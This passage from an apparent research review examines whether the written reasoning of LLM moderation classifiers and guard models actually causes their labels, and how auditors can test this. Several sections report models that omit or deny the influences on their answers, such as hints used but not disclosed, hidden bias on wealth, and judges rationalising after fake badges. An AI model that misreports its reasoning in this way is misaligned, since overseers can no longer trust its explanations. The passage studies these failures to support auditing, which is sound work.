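In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) applied related tests to guard models and concluded that their reasoning mostly justifies a verdict they have already reached. Na first compared accuracy by training two copies of a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on GuardReasoner's training set. One copy learned to write the rationale and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. Both used the same optimiser and training schedule, and Na ran each version three times.

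The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.4. On a smaller model, T5-base, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97, but Na gives this result less weight because that type of model may be prone to compounding errors as it generates text.

LeanGuard, the guard model that Na released, has 395 million parameters, reads the text in a single pass and outputs labels without generating any words. Its average F1 was 82.90, compared with 82.05 for the published 1B version of GuardReasoner, and it used roughly a hundredth of the compute. It still scored 80.56 when Na corrupted 30% of its training labels. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. LeanGuard's architecture and pretraining differ from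 GuardReasoner's, so Na bases the claim about reasoning on the two Llama models and treats LeanGuard as proof that a small classifier can be enough.

This is good evidence that guard models don't need written reasoning to score well on these benchmarks. A guard that does write reasoning may still depend on it, just as someone who does arithmetic on paper may need the paper even if another person gets the same marks working in their head.

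Na uses two further measurements to argue that the reasoning comes after the verdict. If the label the model would give from the input alone matches its label after reasoning with probability at least 1 − ε, the reasoning can correct a wrong initial label in at most a share ε of cases. To estimate ε, Na had the model generate its reasoning several times for each input and took a majority vote over the resulting labels. The final label changed on 5.08% of inputs.

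Resampling doesn't measure ε, because it compares only labels that come after some reasoning and so never includes ŷ₀. For example, a classifier might initially label every reporting post a "violation", then correct the label every time by noting that the user is asking for the account's removal. Its final labels would never change under resampling, even though the reasoning had reversed every initial label.

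More generally, a reliable reasoner should give stable labels. The rate at which labels change under resampling is roughly how often the new reasoning supports a different label, multiplied by how often the label follows when it does. A rate of 5% could mean that the new reasoning supports a different label on 5% of inputs and the label always follows, or that it does so on half of inputs and the label follows a tenth of the time. Only the first classifier would be faithful. An auditor could tell them apart by grouping the samples by their findings. If C is yes in some samples for the reporting post and no in others, the auditor can check whether the labels divide the same way.

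For the other measurement, Na recorded the model's hidden states at an early, a middle and a late token while it was writing its reasoning. A probe fitted to the late state, just before the model gives its verdict, gave about 0.67 confidence that the content was harmful. The same probe also gave about 0.67 when applied to the early state. Na takes the lack of change to mean that the verdict "is fixed before the chain is written".

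The early token is already part of the reasoning, so the model may have written down an important finding by then. Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring before the reasoning began. The value of 0.67 is also hard to interpret. Na reports that the reasoning guard's probabilities for its labels cluster near 0 and 1, and a single figure for each position could hide shifts in opposite directions on different inputs. Even a perfect early prediction would not show that the reasoning had no effect, because in the anachronism result the answer could be predicted in advance and the reasoning text could still change it.

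Na's conclusion may well be right for many ordinary items. A request for bomb-making instructions, for example, takes little deliberation to classify. Na limits the claim to accuracy and robustness, and accepts that a readable rationale can be valuable to an operator even if it never changes the label. One suggestion is to use a label-only guard and generate a rationale only on request, much as with REALGUARD, but that rationale could not be a record of how the guard reached its label.

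### Where written reasoning does help

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) reached a more favourable verdict on reasoning in an earlier study, *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the WildGuardMix safety dataset, with and without rationales from DeepSeek-R1. They also trained a "dual-mode" version on data in which half the examples had rationales. A marker in the prompt turns this version's reasoning on or off. Because both modes use the same weights, comparing them separates the effect of writing a rationale from the effect of training on rationales.

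The researchers tested all versions on standard safety benchmarks and on two sets of custom policies that the models had not trained on. One set, DynaGuardrail, covers areas such as financial and tax advice. The other, CoSA, covers settings where the usual assumptions about harm may not apply, such as a game that permits slurs. The figures are average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Standard benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
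|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Trained on rationales | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 |

Reasoning raises the average score on the standard benchmarks by less than one point on Na's scale, and most of that gain comes from two harder tests. F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.793 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and from 0.879 to 0.938 on the responses in XSTest, which includes safe content that looks unsafe. But the dual-mode model did about as well on both with its reasoning turned off (0.796 and 0.925). Training on rationales seems to have made it a better classifier whether or not it wrote any, much as training on critiques did for ThinkGuard.

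On CoSA, by contrast, the dual-mode model scored 0.865 when it wrote its reasoning and 0.832 when it didn't. A smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.842 with reasoning and 0.797 without. On DynaGuardrail, turning the reasoning on slightly lowered both models' scores, so a new policy alone may not be enough to make reasoning useful. The CoSA policies can contradict what the model learned in training, and working through the policy in writing may help the model follow it instead of its training.

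The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Na compared models on a fixed idea of harm, and Sreedhar and colleagues also found little average benefit from reasoning in that setting. Na used a 1B model and one pass through the training data, while Sreedhar and colleagues used an 8B model, five passes and rationales filtered for quality. Any of these could account for the remaining difference. Na also predicts that reasoning should help with multi-step policies and compositional rules, but Na's benchmarks don't test these. The harassment policy is a small example of such a policy, because its exception reverses the label for a post that contains an insult and a threat. Written findings have the best chance of affecting the label under policies like this.

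Comparing average accuracy with and without reasoning doesn't test causal faithfulness. Reasoning could correct a hundred labels and introduce errors in a hundred others, leaving F1 unchanged. It could also raise F1 overall without affecting the particular decision a user is appealing.

### Keeping or removing the cited evidence

When a classifier cites parts of its input as evidence, a tester can check that evidence by editing the input instead of the reasoning. The evidence is *sufficient* if the classifier gives the same label when it sees only that evidence, and *necessary* if removing it from the input changes the label. Both tests are needed because a classifier that labels everything "violation" would always pass the sufficiency test and always fail the necessity test.

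Kong, Saber and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, applied both to a detector for attacks on industrial equipment. The detector is GPT-4o with a prompt about the equipment's communication protocol. It reads each network message as a string of six short fields, such as the function code and the time since the previous message, and labels it "normal" or "critical". A second call to GPT-4o, which can't change the label, receives the message and the label and copies out the fields that support the label.

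Keeping only the cited fields preserved the label, with no loss of reported confidence, in 95.64% of cases. Removing them changed 73.15% of labels overall, but the rate was 95.27% for "critical" labels and only 44.19% for "normal" ones. A label such as "normal" or "no violation" often rests on the absence of anything suspicious, which a quotation can't show. Removing fields may also have changed some labels by damaging the message, since the detector is instructed to treat malformed function codes as critical.

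The results for critical messages are impressive and show that the cited fields matter to the label. But, as with ARBITER's evidence phrases, the model listed the fields after the label, so the list had no part in the decision. Kong and colleagues also don't report what happens when other fields are removed at random. Removing three of the six fields takes away half of the message, which might change the label whichever fields are removed.

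In a harder test, the second call proposed a single edit that should reverse the label. The edit worked in only 23.43% of cases, so the model was much better at identifying fields that mattered than at predicting what would change its decision. This matters for appeals, where a user would like to know which fact would have had to be different for the post to stay up.

The tests are somewhat hard to apply to moderation, because meaning in ordinary language depends on context. In the reporting post, the evidence for "no violation" is the opening about a stranger and the closing request. Removing both is a good test of finding C, because only the quoted abuse remains and the label should change to "violation". But almost any classifier would label "Please report the account" on its own as "no violation", since it contains nothing objectionable.

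### Editing one fact

A tester can avoid broken text by changing one fact in the post and leaving the rest intact. Suppose the tester changes the last sentence of the reporting post to "Pass it on." Finding C should then change from yes to no, and the label from "no violation" to "violation". If the label changes and C doesn't, something the findings omit has affected the decision. If C changes and the label doesn't, the classifier isn't applying the exception.

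*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general measure. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the ages or genders of two job candidates, and writes versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers then calculate two numbers for each concept k.

The *causal effect* is how far the distribution of the model's answers Y moves when the concept changes from its original value to another value k′, averaged over the alternatives:

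CE(x, k) = average over k′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with k′) ‖ P(Y | x) ).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. The *explanation-implied effect*, EE(x, k), is the share of the model's explanations that cite the concept as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. The score is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that actually affect the answers.

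One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. One man asks for help with measurements, the other checks the oven, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this couldn't be determined. All of its explanations cited what the men were doing, which had a causal effect of only 0.03, and none cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o frequently chose the man asking for help. It had attributed its earlier answers to the question's ambiguity, but the question was just as ambiguous without the men's wealth. The researchers think safety training taught the model to avoid making a judgment when social identity comes up.

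The correlation for that question was −0.34. A correlation based on only three concepts is very uncertain, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that shares information across questions. They calculate their overall scores, with 90% credible intervals, from 30 questions per task and 50 responses to each version of a question.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
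| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and all three models are now old. The individual patterns are more useful than the scores. If a policy team learned that its classifier was reacting to a poster's dialect or religion, while the classifier's findings mentioned only insults, the team would know what to fix.

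A good result on this test is weaker evidence than a bad one. If changing the post's last sentence changes both finding C and the label, the label may have followed from the finding, or the model may have used the new sentence separately to write C and to choose the label. To find out whether the label depends on the finding, the tester has to alter the finding while leaving the post unchanged.

### Planting a cue

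A tester can also add something that shouldn't affect the label, such as a note above the abusive post claiming that a senior moderator has already cleared it. The tester runs the classifier with and without the note, picks out the posts whose labels moved towards the note's suggestion, and counts how often the reasoning mentions the note. If the note changed the label but the reasoning discusses only insults and quotations, the reasoning has left out a cause.

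Turpin and colleagues brought this approach to wide attention in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Matton and colleagues, Turpin's team designed tasks to draw out biased answers and found that the models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. In one task, they added weak evidence to ambiguous questions about two people, so that a model could justify a stereotyped choice by citing something one of them had said or done.

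Reasoning models write at much greater length, but they also often omit what influenced their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by placing hints to the answer in benchmark questions. According to Santano's *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), the models disclosed the hints in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used them. Santano also cites 2026 work by Walden and Wanner in which models denied relying on hints even when asked directly. Asking a classifier whether something influenced it is therefore not a substitute for the experiment.

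In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) planted cues for LLM judges. This task is closer to moderation because a judge also applies stated criteria to a text. Each judge compared two summaries of a document, one from an LLM and one from an older extraction method. The researchers kept the summaries fixed and varied their labels: no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or a credible-looking badge that carried no information. In a fifth condition, they showed the swapped labels first and then revealed the correct ones.

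They measured changes in the explanations as well as in the rankings. When the judge gave the same ranking with no labels and with swapped labels, they compared its two explanations using the distance (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between numerical representations of the texts. A large distance means that the judge gave different reasons for the same ranking after seeing the false labels. Rewording alone would produce some distance, so they also checked whether the explanation moved towards the language associated with the label.

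Tapwal and colleagues report that judges rationalised substantially in response to labels and badges, and that longer or more confident wording could shift both the ranking and the explanation when the summaries were identical. Making judges record and lock their evidence before scoring markedly reduced the effect. In moderation, the equivalent of a badge might be the number of users who have reported a post, or a verified mark on the account.

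Their formal definition of a faithful explanation shows how easily these ideas diverge. It requires that, given the evidence X, seeing the explanation e doesn't change the probability of a ranking y:

P(y | X, e) = P(y | X).

A judge could satisfy this equation while ignoring its own explanations. It would violate the equation if its explanations varied from run to run and its rankings followed them, even though those explanations would be causally faithful in the sense used here. Tapwal and colleagues test whether rankings and explanations stay stable when irrelevant cues change, rather than testing the equation directly. That stability is valuable, but it is different from causal faithfulness. Planted cues also reveal only the influences that the tester thought to plant. The classifier behind Output 3, for example, might ignore every badge and report count and still decide by the word "worthless".

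### Scanning records for consistency

All of these tests require running the model again, which an auditor with only stored records can't do. Santano proposes a scan that works on finished transcripts. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the question, reasoning and answer, and judges whether the answer matches where the reasoning was heading. It sorts failures into six types, including "reasoning reversal", where the answer differs from the conclusion reached in the reasoning, and "reasoning abandonment", where the answer doesn't take into account considerations raised in the reasoning.

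Santano tested the scanner on 60 labelled transcripts, many of them edited to contain a known fault. Overall precision was 0.96 and recall 0.71, so its warnings were usually right but it missed more than a quarter of the faults. It correctly identified none of the five transcripts whose reasoning contradicted itself.

The scan then covered transcripts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b on several safety evaluations. The first two are newer than any of the models that Cox or Matton and their colleagues tested. Inconsistency rates ranged from 0% to 26%. They were generally higher on multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation than on open-ended ethical questions, where Gemini and DeepSeek had rates of about 1%. Gemini had the highest rate, but Google's interface provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from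 differences between the summary and the full reasoning.

Santano distinguishes consistency from faithfulness and claims to detect only consistency. Like ConsisGuard's entailment score, the scan tests whether the written answer follows from the written reasoning. Even a detected failure doesn't show whether the reasoning produced the label. In Output 2, for example, the findings did produce the label, but the classifier drew the wrong conclusion from them.

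Outputs 3 and 4 show the limit most clearly. The scan would probably pass Output 3, whose reasoning supports its label but had no effect on it. The scan might well flag Output 4 because its reasoning, "Name, insult, no quote, so yes", is very thin, and one of Santano's six types is reasoning too thin to have plausibly produced the answer.

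## Instructing the classifier in words how to reason

A self-report design leaves the method of labeling a post up to the model. Developers can instead specify the method in the prompt with a *reasoning instruction*, which describes in ordinary language the steps the model should take before it labels the post. The model still writes the findings and chooses the label, so the instruction helps an auditor only to the extent that the model follows it.

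### What an instruction can specify

*Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024), an article for Tech Policy Press, gives some of the most detailed advice. Willner had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti had led a civic integrity team at Meta. Their sample hate speech policy defines its terms and numbers its steps. The model first checks whether the text is non-hateful and, if so, applies that label and stops. Otherwise, it considers three other categories and picks the most severe one that applies. Willner and Chakrabarti also advise listing each category's exclusions before its inclusions.

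They compare the categories to a series of sieves, in which a post that fits an early category never reaches the later ones. They therefore put the most common categories first, and move a category up if missing it would have serious consequences. They base this advice on their own experiments and experience with the models of early 2024, which they call brittle, but give no figures. If it still holds, the order of the checks can affect the label even when the policy's logic doesn't depend on order. For a rule such as "A and B and not C", a model may give different labels depending on whether it reads C first or last.

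Stopping early saves time but leaves a less complete audit record. If the harassment classifier checked C first and stopped there, the record for the reporting post would contain only "C: yes". An auditor couldn't tell whether the classifier would have got A and B right.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the open-source safety group ROOST, recommends four parts for a policy prompt: instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and four to six short examples near the boundary. It also advises developers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to human reviewers. Developers can also require the model to cite the rules it applied. OpenAI says the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens works best.

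Vague words are best avoided because they let the model fall back on associations it already has. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content under written policies, gives the example of a rule against "offensive content about protected groups". A model can apply that rule using broad cultural associations with offensiveness. If the policy instead defines violence in an unusual way and lists specific groups, the model has to use the text to get the labels right.

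*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with different amounts of policy text, using 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Only 2.7% of these posts were unsafe, so the F1 scores depend on about 27 posts. On RuleSafe-VL, a moderation benchmark, added rules and reasoning prompts produced only small and inconsistent gains.

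Detailed instructions also do little for a model that doesn't respond to them. A version of Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their labels. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts. The citations were more useful for comparing models. The two models tended to cite the same rules when they gave the same label, but their citations diverged when they disagreed. A policy team could use these differences to find the rules that cause disagreements, although the citations are still the models' own reports of their reasoning.

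### An instruction for the harassment policy

A short instruction for the harassment policy might read:

> Treat quoted words as part of the post. Answer each question yes or no, and copy the words that support each yes.
>
> - A: Does the post target an identifiable private person?
> - B: Does the post demean or threaten that person?
> - C: Does the post quote the abuse in order to report or condemn it?
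>
> Write "violation" if A and B are yes and C is no. Otherwise write "no violation".
>
> For example, A, B and C are all yes for this post, so the label is "no violation": "My neighbour wrote 'Tom Reyes is a rat and he'll pay for it.' Can a moderator step in?"

For the reporting post, a model that follows these instructions copies "Dana Whitlock from the Mill Road bakery" for A, and "worthless thief" and "make her sorry" for B. For C it copies "A stranger put this up about my sister" and "Please report the account", so step 4 gives "no violation". For the abusive post, the model finds nothing to copy for C, answers no, and writes "violation".

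The model can go wrong at several points. For example, after answering yes to A and B, it might write "C: no" without looking for a quotation. *LPG* (2026), which describes another guard model, warns that a model reasoning in free form tends to skim the policy and fall back on safety habits from training. To prevent this, it uses a fixed three-stage trace, in which the model must state how it interprets the user's intent before it considers the policy.

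Developers can also check the output for gaps. The evaluator in *AdaGuard* (2026) checks whether the model has written a separate block of reasoning for every policy and whether the final decision follows logically from the reasoning. This would catch a missing answer to C, but would be less likely to catch a model that wrote "C: no" without considering C.

The model can also misread the exception. "Report" in question C could mean alerting a moderator or telling other people what happened. If the sister had ended her post with "People should know what he's saying about her", a model that took "report" to mean alerting a moderator might answer no.

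Finally, the model can answer all three questions correctly and still write the wrong label, as in Output 2. Step 4 states the decision rule, but the model applies it by generating more text.

*Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes a way to test whether a model follows an exception in a codebook, the manual social scientists use for labelling texts, without relying on the model's stated findings. The test varies whether the text triggers the exception and whether the codebook contains it. For the harassment policy, a tester would run both posts under the policy with and without C. Only the reporting post under the policy with C should give "no violation", and the other three runs should give "violation". If the reporting post also gets "no violation" under the policy without C, the model is probably applying a definition of harassment other than the policy's. Two small models did poorly on this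 kind of test, but they are now old. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) uses a related approach, putting definitions, category names and worked examples in conflict to see which the model follows.

### Findings before or after the label

The instruction asks for the findings before the label because reasons written after a label, like ThinkGuard's critiques, can't have produced it. Findings written first can influence the label, but they don't always. Probes used by Cox and colleagues suggest that a model may already favour an answer before it writes any reasoning.

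gpt-oss-safeguard writes its chain of thought in a separate channel before it produces the label or the rationale. This order is easy to misjudge because OpenAI advises developers to ask the model to "decide, then justify briefly", and the sample output places the violation field before the rationale. A platform that stores only the final output therefore discards the chain of thought, which might have influenced the label, and keeps only a rationale written too late to do so.

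OpenAI also says that the model reasons more carefully when developers require a rationale. The rationale comes last, but the request for it is in the prompt from the start and can therefore affect the chain of thought. The guide gives no measurements of this effect.

Evidence on whether explaining before labelling improves accuracy is mixed. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), the order significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy on three datasets, mostly in favour of giving the label first, but did not significantly affect Gemini 1.5's. In *FEANEL* (2025), GPT-4o classified errors in schoolchildren's English. Explaining first improved the classifications but made the explanations worse when the prompt contained no example, and was better in almost every respect when it contained a detailed one.

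Training can also make the order matter. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that models predicted disease less well after they were fine-tuned to write a rationale before the diagnosis. Performance recovered when the models were trained on the same rationales with the diagnosis first. The model that wrote those rationales had been given the correct diagnosis, much like the teacher models that wrote rationales for guard models. A model that has to write such a rationale before it has the answer may write a wrong one and then follow it to a wrong answer.

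None of these experiments involved moderation, and requiring structured output can itself reduce accuracy. An auditor still has a reason to prefer findings first, even if that order doesn't improve accuracy.

### Cisco's detailed definitions

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, took written instructions much further. For each category of harm, they wrote a document called a *constitution* and gave a model the whole document each time it labelled a conversation. They work at Cisco, which sells classifiers of this kind and so has a commercial interest in the results.

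Each constitution has ten parts, including definitions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. Under it, the model should flag a conversation only if there is a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and a flowchart sets the order in which to check them. A later revision added a ruling that threats quoted in order to report them don't count as harmful content, which would cover the sister's post.

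Models give two labels, one for whether the user intended harm and one for whether harmful content appeared. Berlin and Swanda look for gaps in a constitution by giving it to models from different companies and finding conversations on which the models disagree. An AI system traces each disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts a correction, which a person reviews.

They compared the constitutions with one-paragraph definitions on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each of three categories, they sampled 200 conversations that an existing system had flagged and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless, then weighted the results to match normal traffic. Six models labelled every conversation under both definitions. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations the other five models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about harassing intent.

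| Model | Paragraph | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 |

The result for GPT-5.4 Mini matches the largest reduction the researchers report, a factor of 57. These improvements are large, but some of the extra agreement may come from flagging less. Harassment is rare in this traffic, at about 9 conversations in 1,000, and two models that never flagged anything would agree perfectly. Under the harassment constitution, models should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present.

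The researchers also compared models with people on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing AI systems. Three models and three human annotators judged intent using the same constitutions. For non-violent crime, the models were not unanimous on 84.2 conversations per 1,000, and the people on 301.0. The gap was much smaller for harassment (37.9 against 43.4), a difference of about two of the 392 conversations.

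Piracy may explain much of the human disagreement about crime. The constitution lists it as a crime, but three of four annotators didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases, while the human rate of 301.0 corresponds to about 118 conversations in total. The annotators seem to have put their own view of piracy ahead of the constitution, which is a failure to follow instructions, but a narrower one than the headline figures suggest. Briefing them on piracy might have removed much of the gap.

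GPT-5.4 Nano, the weakest of the OpenAI models, often failed to follow the written logic. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not. Nano reacted to harmful keywords without applying the exclusions that followed, such as when it treated fictional characters as real targets. On the harassment policy, a model like this might answer A and B from the wording of the post and never properly consider C. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b mostly stayed close to the larger models, even though the constitution is far longer than the 400 to 600 tokens OpenAI recommends.

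Berlin and Swanda conclude that LLMs follow the written specification more faithfully than human annotators do, but most of their evidence concerns labels. The prompt tells the model to identify the relevant criteria, evaluate the conversation against each one and check the result against the examples. Yet the output allows only 200 characters of reasoning before the labels, too few to record all those checks. The models could agree because they all followed the flowchart, or because they share similar ideas about harassment and the specification led them all to flag less. Berlin and Swanda didn't remove parts of the specification to see which ones mattered.

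High accuracy would not show that the classifier follows the written rules. Tai and Li (2026) point out in *When F1 Is Not Enough* that a model can match the reference labels by using other cues.

### Instructions with two readings

A model can follow an instruction carefully and still go wrong if the wording is ambiguous. Ambiguous wording appears even in published examples of good practice, such as a sample spam policy from OpenAI. The policy has severity levels SP0, SP2, SP3 and SP4, and says to lower the severity of unclear cases by one. For an unclear SP2 post, that could mean SP0, which allows the post, or SP1, which doesn't exist.

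The sample hate speech policy from Willner and Chakrabarti has a less obvious ambiguity. Its least severe category covers hateful language in a passage that isn't hateful as a whole, such as a post quoting a dehumanising remark to condemn it. If the model counts quoted words as the post's own, the post also fits the more severe category for dehumanising text. The model must choose the most severe category that applies, so it would put the post there instead of in the category meant for quotations. This is why the harassment instruction above states how to treat quoted words.

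Longer documents reduce ambiguity but can introduce new conflicts. Under the Cisco constitutions, the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found that most cases were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. In more than 20 of them, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational content.

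When a classifier makes a mistake, the policy team needs to know whether the model broke a clear rule or the rule was unclear. Tai and Li propose reviewing five to ten examples of each recurring error. If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the problem is the model. If the rule supports the model's answer, or similar texts have different reference labels, the problem is the reference labels. If the rule is incomplete or contradictory, the team should rewrite it and test the new version on different texts. Some cases can't be resolved by better wording alone and need a new policy decision.

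High agreement among human annotators can hide gaps in a codebook. Tai and Li cite a codebook for classifying statements about European summits, on which trained annotators reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent annotators who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some questions in training and discussion without adding the answers to the codebook, which is all an LLM is given.

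Fixing the wording of a codebook can help, though the benefit may be limited to the categories that were revised. In a codebook for political violence, Tai and Li clarified the catch-all category "Other" and its boundary with assassinations. On new documents, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, but the average F1 across all twelve categories barely changed (0.731 to 0.734).

*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) examines how models handle a word with two readings. In a draft-verify-revise pipeline, one LLM writes a draft, a second criticises it and a third uses the criticism to revise it. A platform might use a similar pipeline to check a classifier's findings. Ekekezie wrote the draft and the criticism in advance and asked the third model only whether the criticism was correct.

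In one example, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug, and the record includes the field "Previous Dose: 15mg". The draft proposes raising the dose to 25 mg, and the instructions require it to name the "previous dose" to return to if there are side effects. The sensible answer is 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change. A model that matches the phrase to the field label will choose 15 mg.

Ekekezie tested six models with different amounts of reasoning on ten such scenarios, each in three versions. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on correct and incorrect criticisms, so guessing scores 0.5. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 0.156, which means it was consistently choosing the wrong reading. It scored 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 0.94 at every setting.

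In 1,073 trials, a model wrongly rejected a correct criticism. A separate LLM judged that the stated rationale mentioned the right reading in 722 of these trials, but that the verdict rested on it in only 25. For example, models would acknowledge that "going back" usually means returning to the dose just before the change, but still follow the field label. A classifier answering question C could similarly write that the sister is telling people about abuse to condemn it, then answer no because she hasn't contacted a moderator.

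The scenarios are artificial and involve only one ambiguous word, so they show that this failure happens but not how common it is in moderation. Ekekezie recommends stating what each context-dependent term refers to. Question C could ask whether the post quotes the abuse "to alert moderators, to tell others that it happened, or to condemn it".

In two trials of the same experiment, GPT-5-mini also gave a verdict that contradicted its rationale, an error that clearer wording would not fix. The output format put the rationale before the verdict, but both times the model rejected the criticism in its rationale and then answered "correct". In one of the trials, that happened to be the right verdict. Ekekezie didn't measure how often verdicts contradicted rationales.

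## Computing the label from the findings by a fixed rule

When GPT-5-mini rejected a criticism in its rationale and then answered "correct", the output format allowed it to write either verdict. A developer can take that choice away. The model still reads the post and states the findings, but ordinary code applies the decision rule:

y = g(f),

where f is the list of findings and g is the rule. A *deterministic constraint* is any mechanism outside the model's discretion that allows only the label g(f). The content can then affect the label only through the findings. Entailment holds for every decision, and changing a finding changes the label whenever the rule says it should. How the model arrived at the findings is as hidden as before.

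### From policy text to stored record

Someone first has to divide the policy into questions, give each question a closed set of answers, and specify how the answers combine. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), the moderation benchmark, names several relations between parts of a policy. An exception lifts a prohibition, a gating rule must be satisfied before another rule applies, and a threshold rule shifts another rule's boundary. The benchmark also separates rules about observable content from "justification" rules about purpose. In the harassment policy, A and B concern content, and C is a justification that works as an exception. For images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) adds an earlier step, rewriting the rules in more objective terms so that a model can judge their preconditions.

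The model then answers the questions and copies the words that support each answer. It can do this in one response or in a separate call for each question. Separate calls cost more, but their prompts can leave out the rule. If a prompt includes the rule, the model can settle on "violation" first and then choose answers that produce that label. Working backwards is harder when the prompt asks only whether a post quotes abuse in order to report it.

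Finally, code computes the label and the system stores the audit record. For the reporting post, the record might contain:

- Policy: harassment, version 3
- A: yes ("Dana Whitlock from the Mill Road bakery")
- B: yes ("worthless thief", "make her sorry")
- C: yes ("Please report the account")
- Rule: version 2, "violation" if A and B and not C
- Label: no violation

The full record also needs the post and the versions of the model and prompt, so that an auditor who doubts a finding can see what produced it.

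### Where to put the constraint

The simplest option is to leave the label out of the model's output. The format has keys for A, B and C but none for a conclusion. Output 2, with three correct findings and the wrong label, can't occur because the model has nowhere to write "violation".

*Constrained decoding* keeps the label in the output but removes the choice. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software can set the probability of forbidden tokens to zero. Once the model has written its findings, the software computes g(f) and forbids every other label:

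p′(y | policy, x, f) = 1 if y = g(f), and 0 otherwise.

Developers often use constrained decoding just to keep outputs in a valid format, but that doesn't tie the label to the findings. The order of the fields also matters. If the label comes first, the model chooses it freely and the constraint then forces the findings to fit. After "violation", the only permitted answers would be yes, yes and no. The record would follow the rule even though the label had determined the findings.

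A *validator* lets the model write both the findings and the label, then compares the label with g(f). If they differ, the validator can reject the output and run the model again, repair the label, or escalate the post to a person. For Output 2, repairing the label gives "no violation", which is correct, and escalation shows a reviewer the contradiction. Running the model again is riskier because it might keep "violation" and change C to no, and that output would pass the check with a false finding.

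A validator has the advantage of recording the label the model would have chosen. If that label often differs from g(f), the findings or the rule may be wrong, so the posts where they differ are worth reading. A system that never asks the model for a label doesn't provide this warning.

A hard rule applied to the post itself is also deterministic, but it doesn't compute the label from the findings. Suppose a platform adds a filter that labels any post containing "worthless" a violation, whatever the model found. The filter would remove the sister's post with "C: yes" in its record, and the findings would not explain the removal. This filter is the classifier behind Output 3 written as code. If the platform needs such a check, it can make the result a fourth finding, D, and include D in g, so that the record shows what decided the case.

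### When the model cannot tell

Yes/no questions force the model to guess when the post doesn't contain the answer. For example, the post "Look at this: 'Dana Whitlock from the Mill Road bakery is a worthless thief.'" quotes abuse but doesn't show whether the poster condemns the words or enjoys them. The best answer to question C is "cannot tell", and the rule has to specify how to handle that answer.

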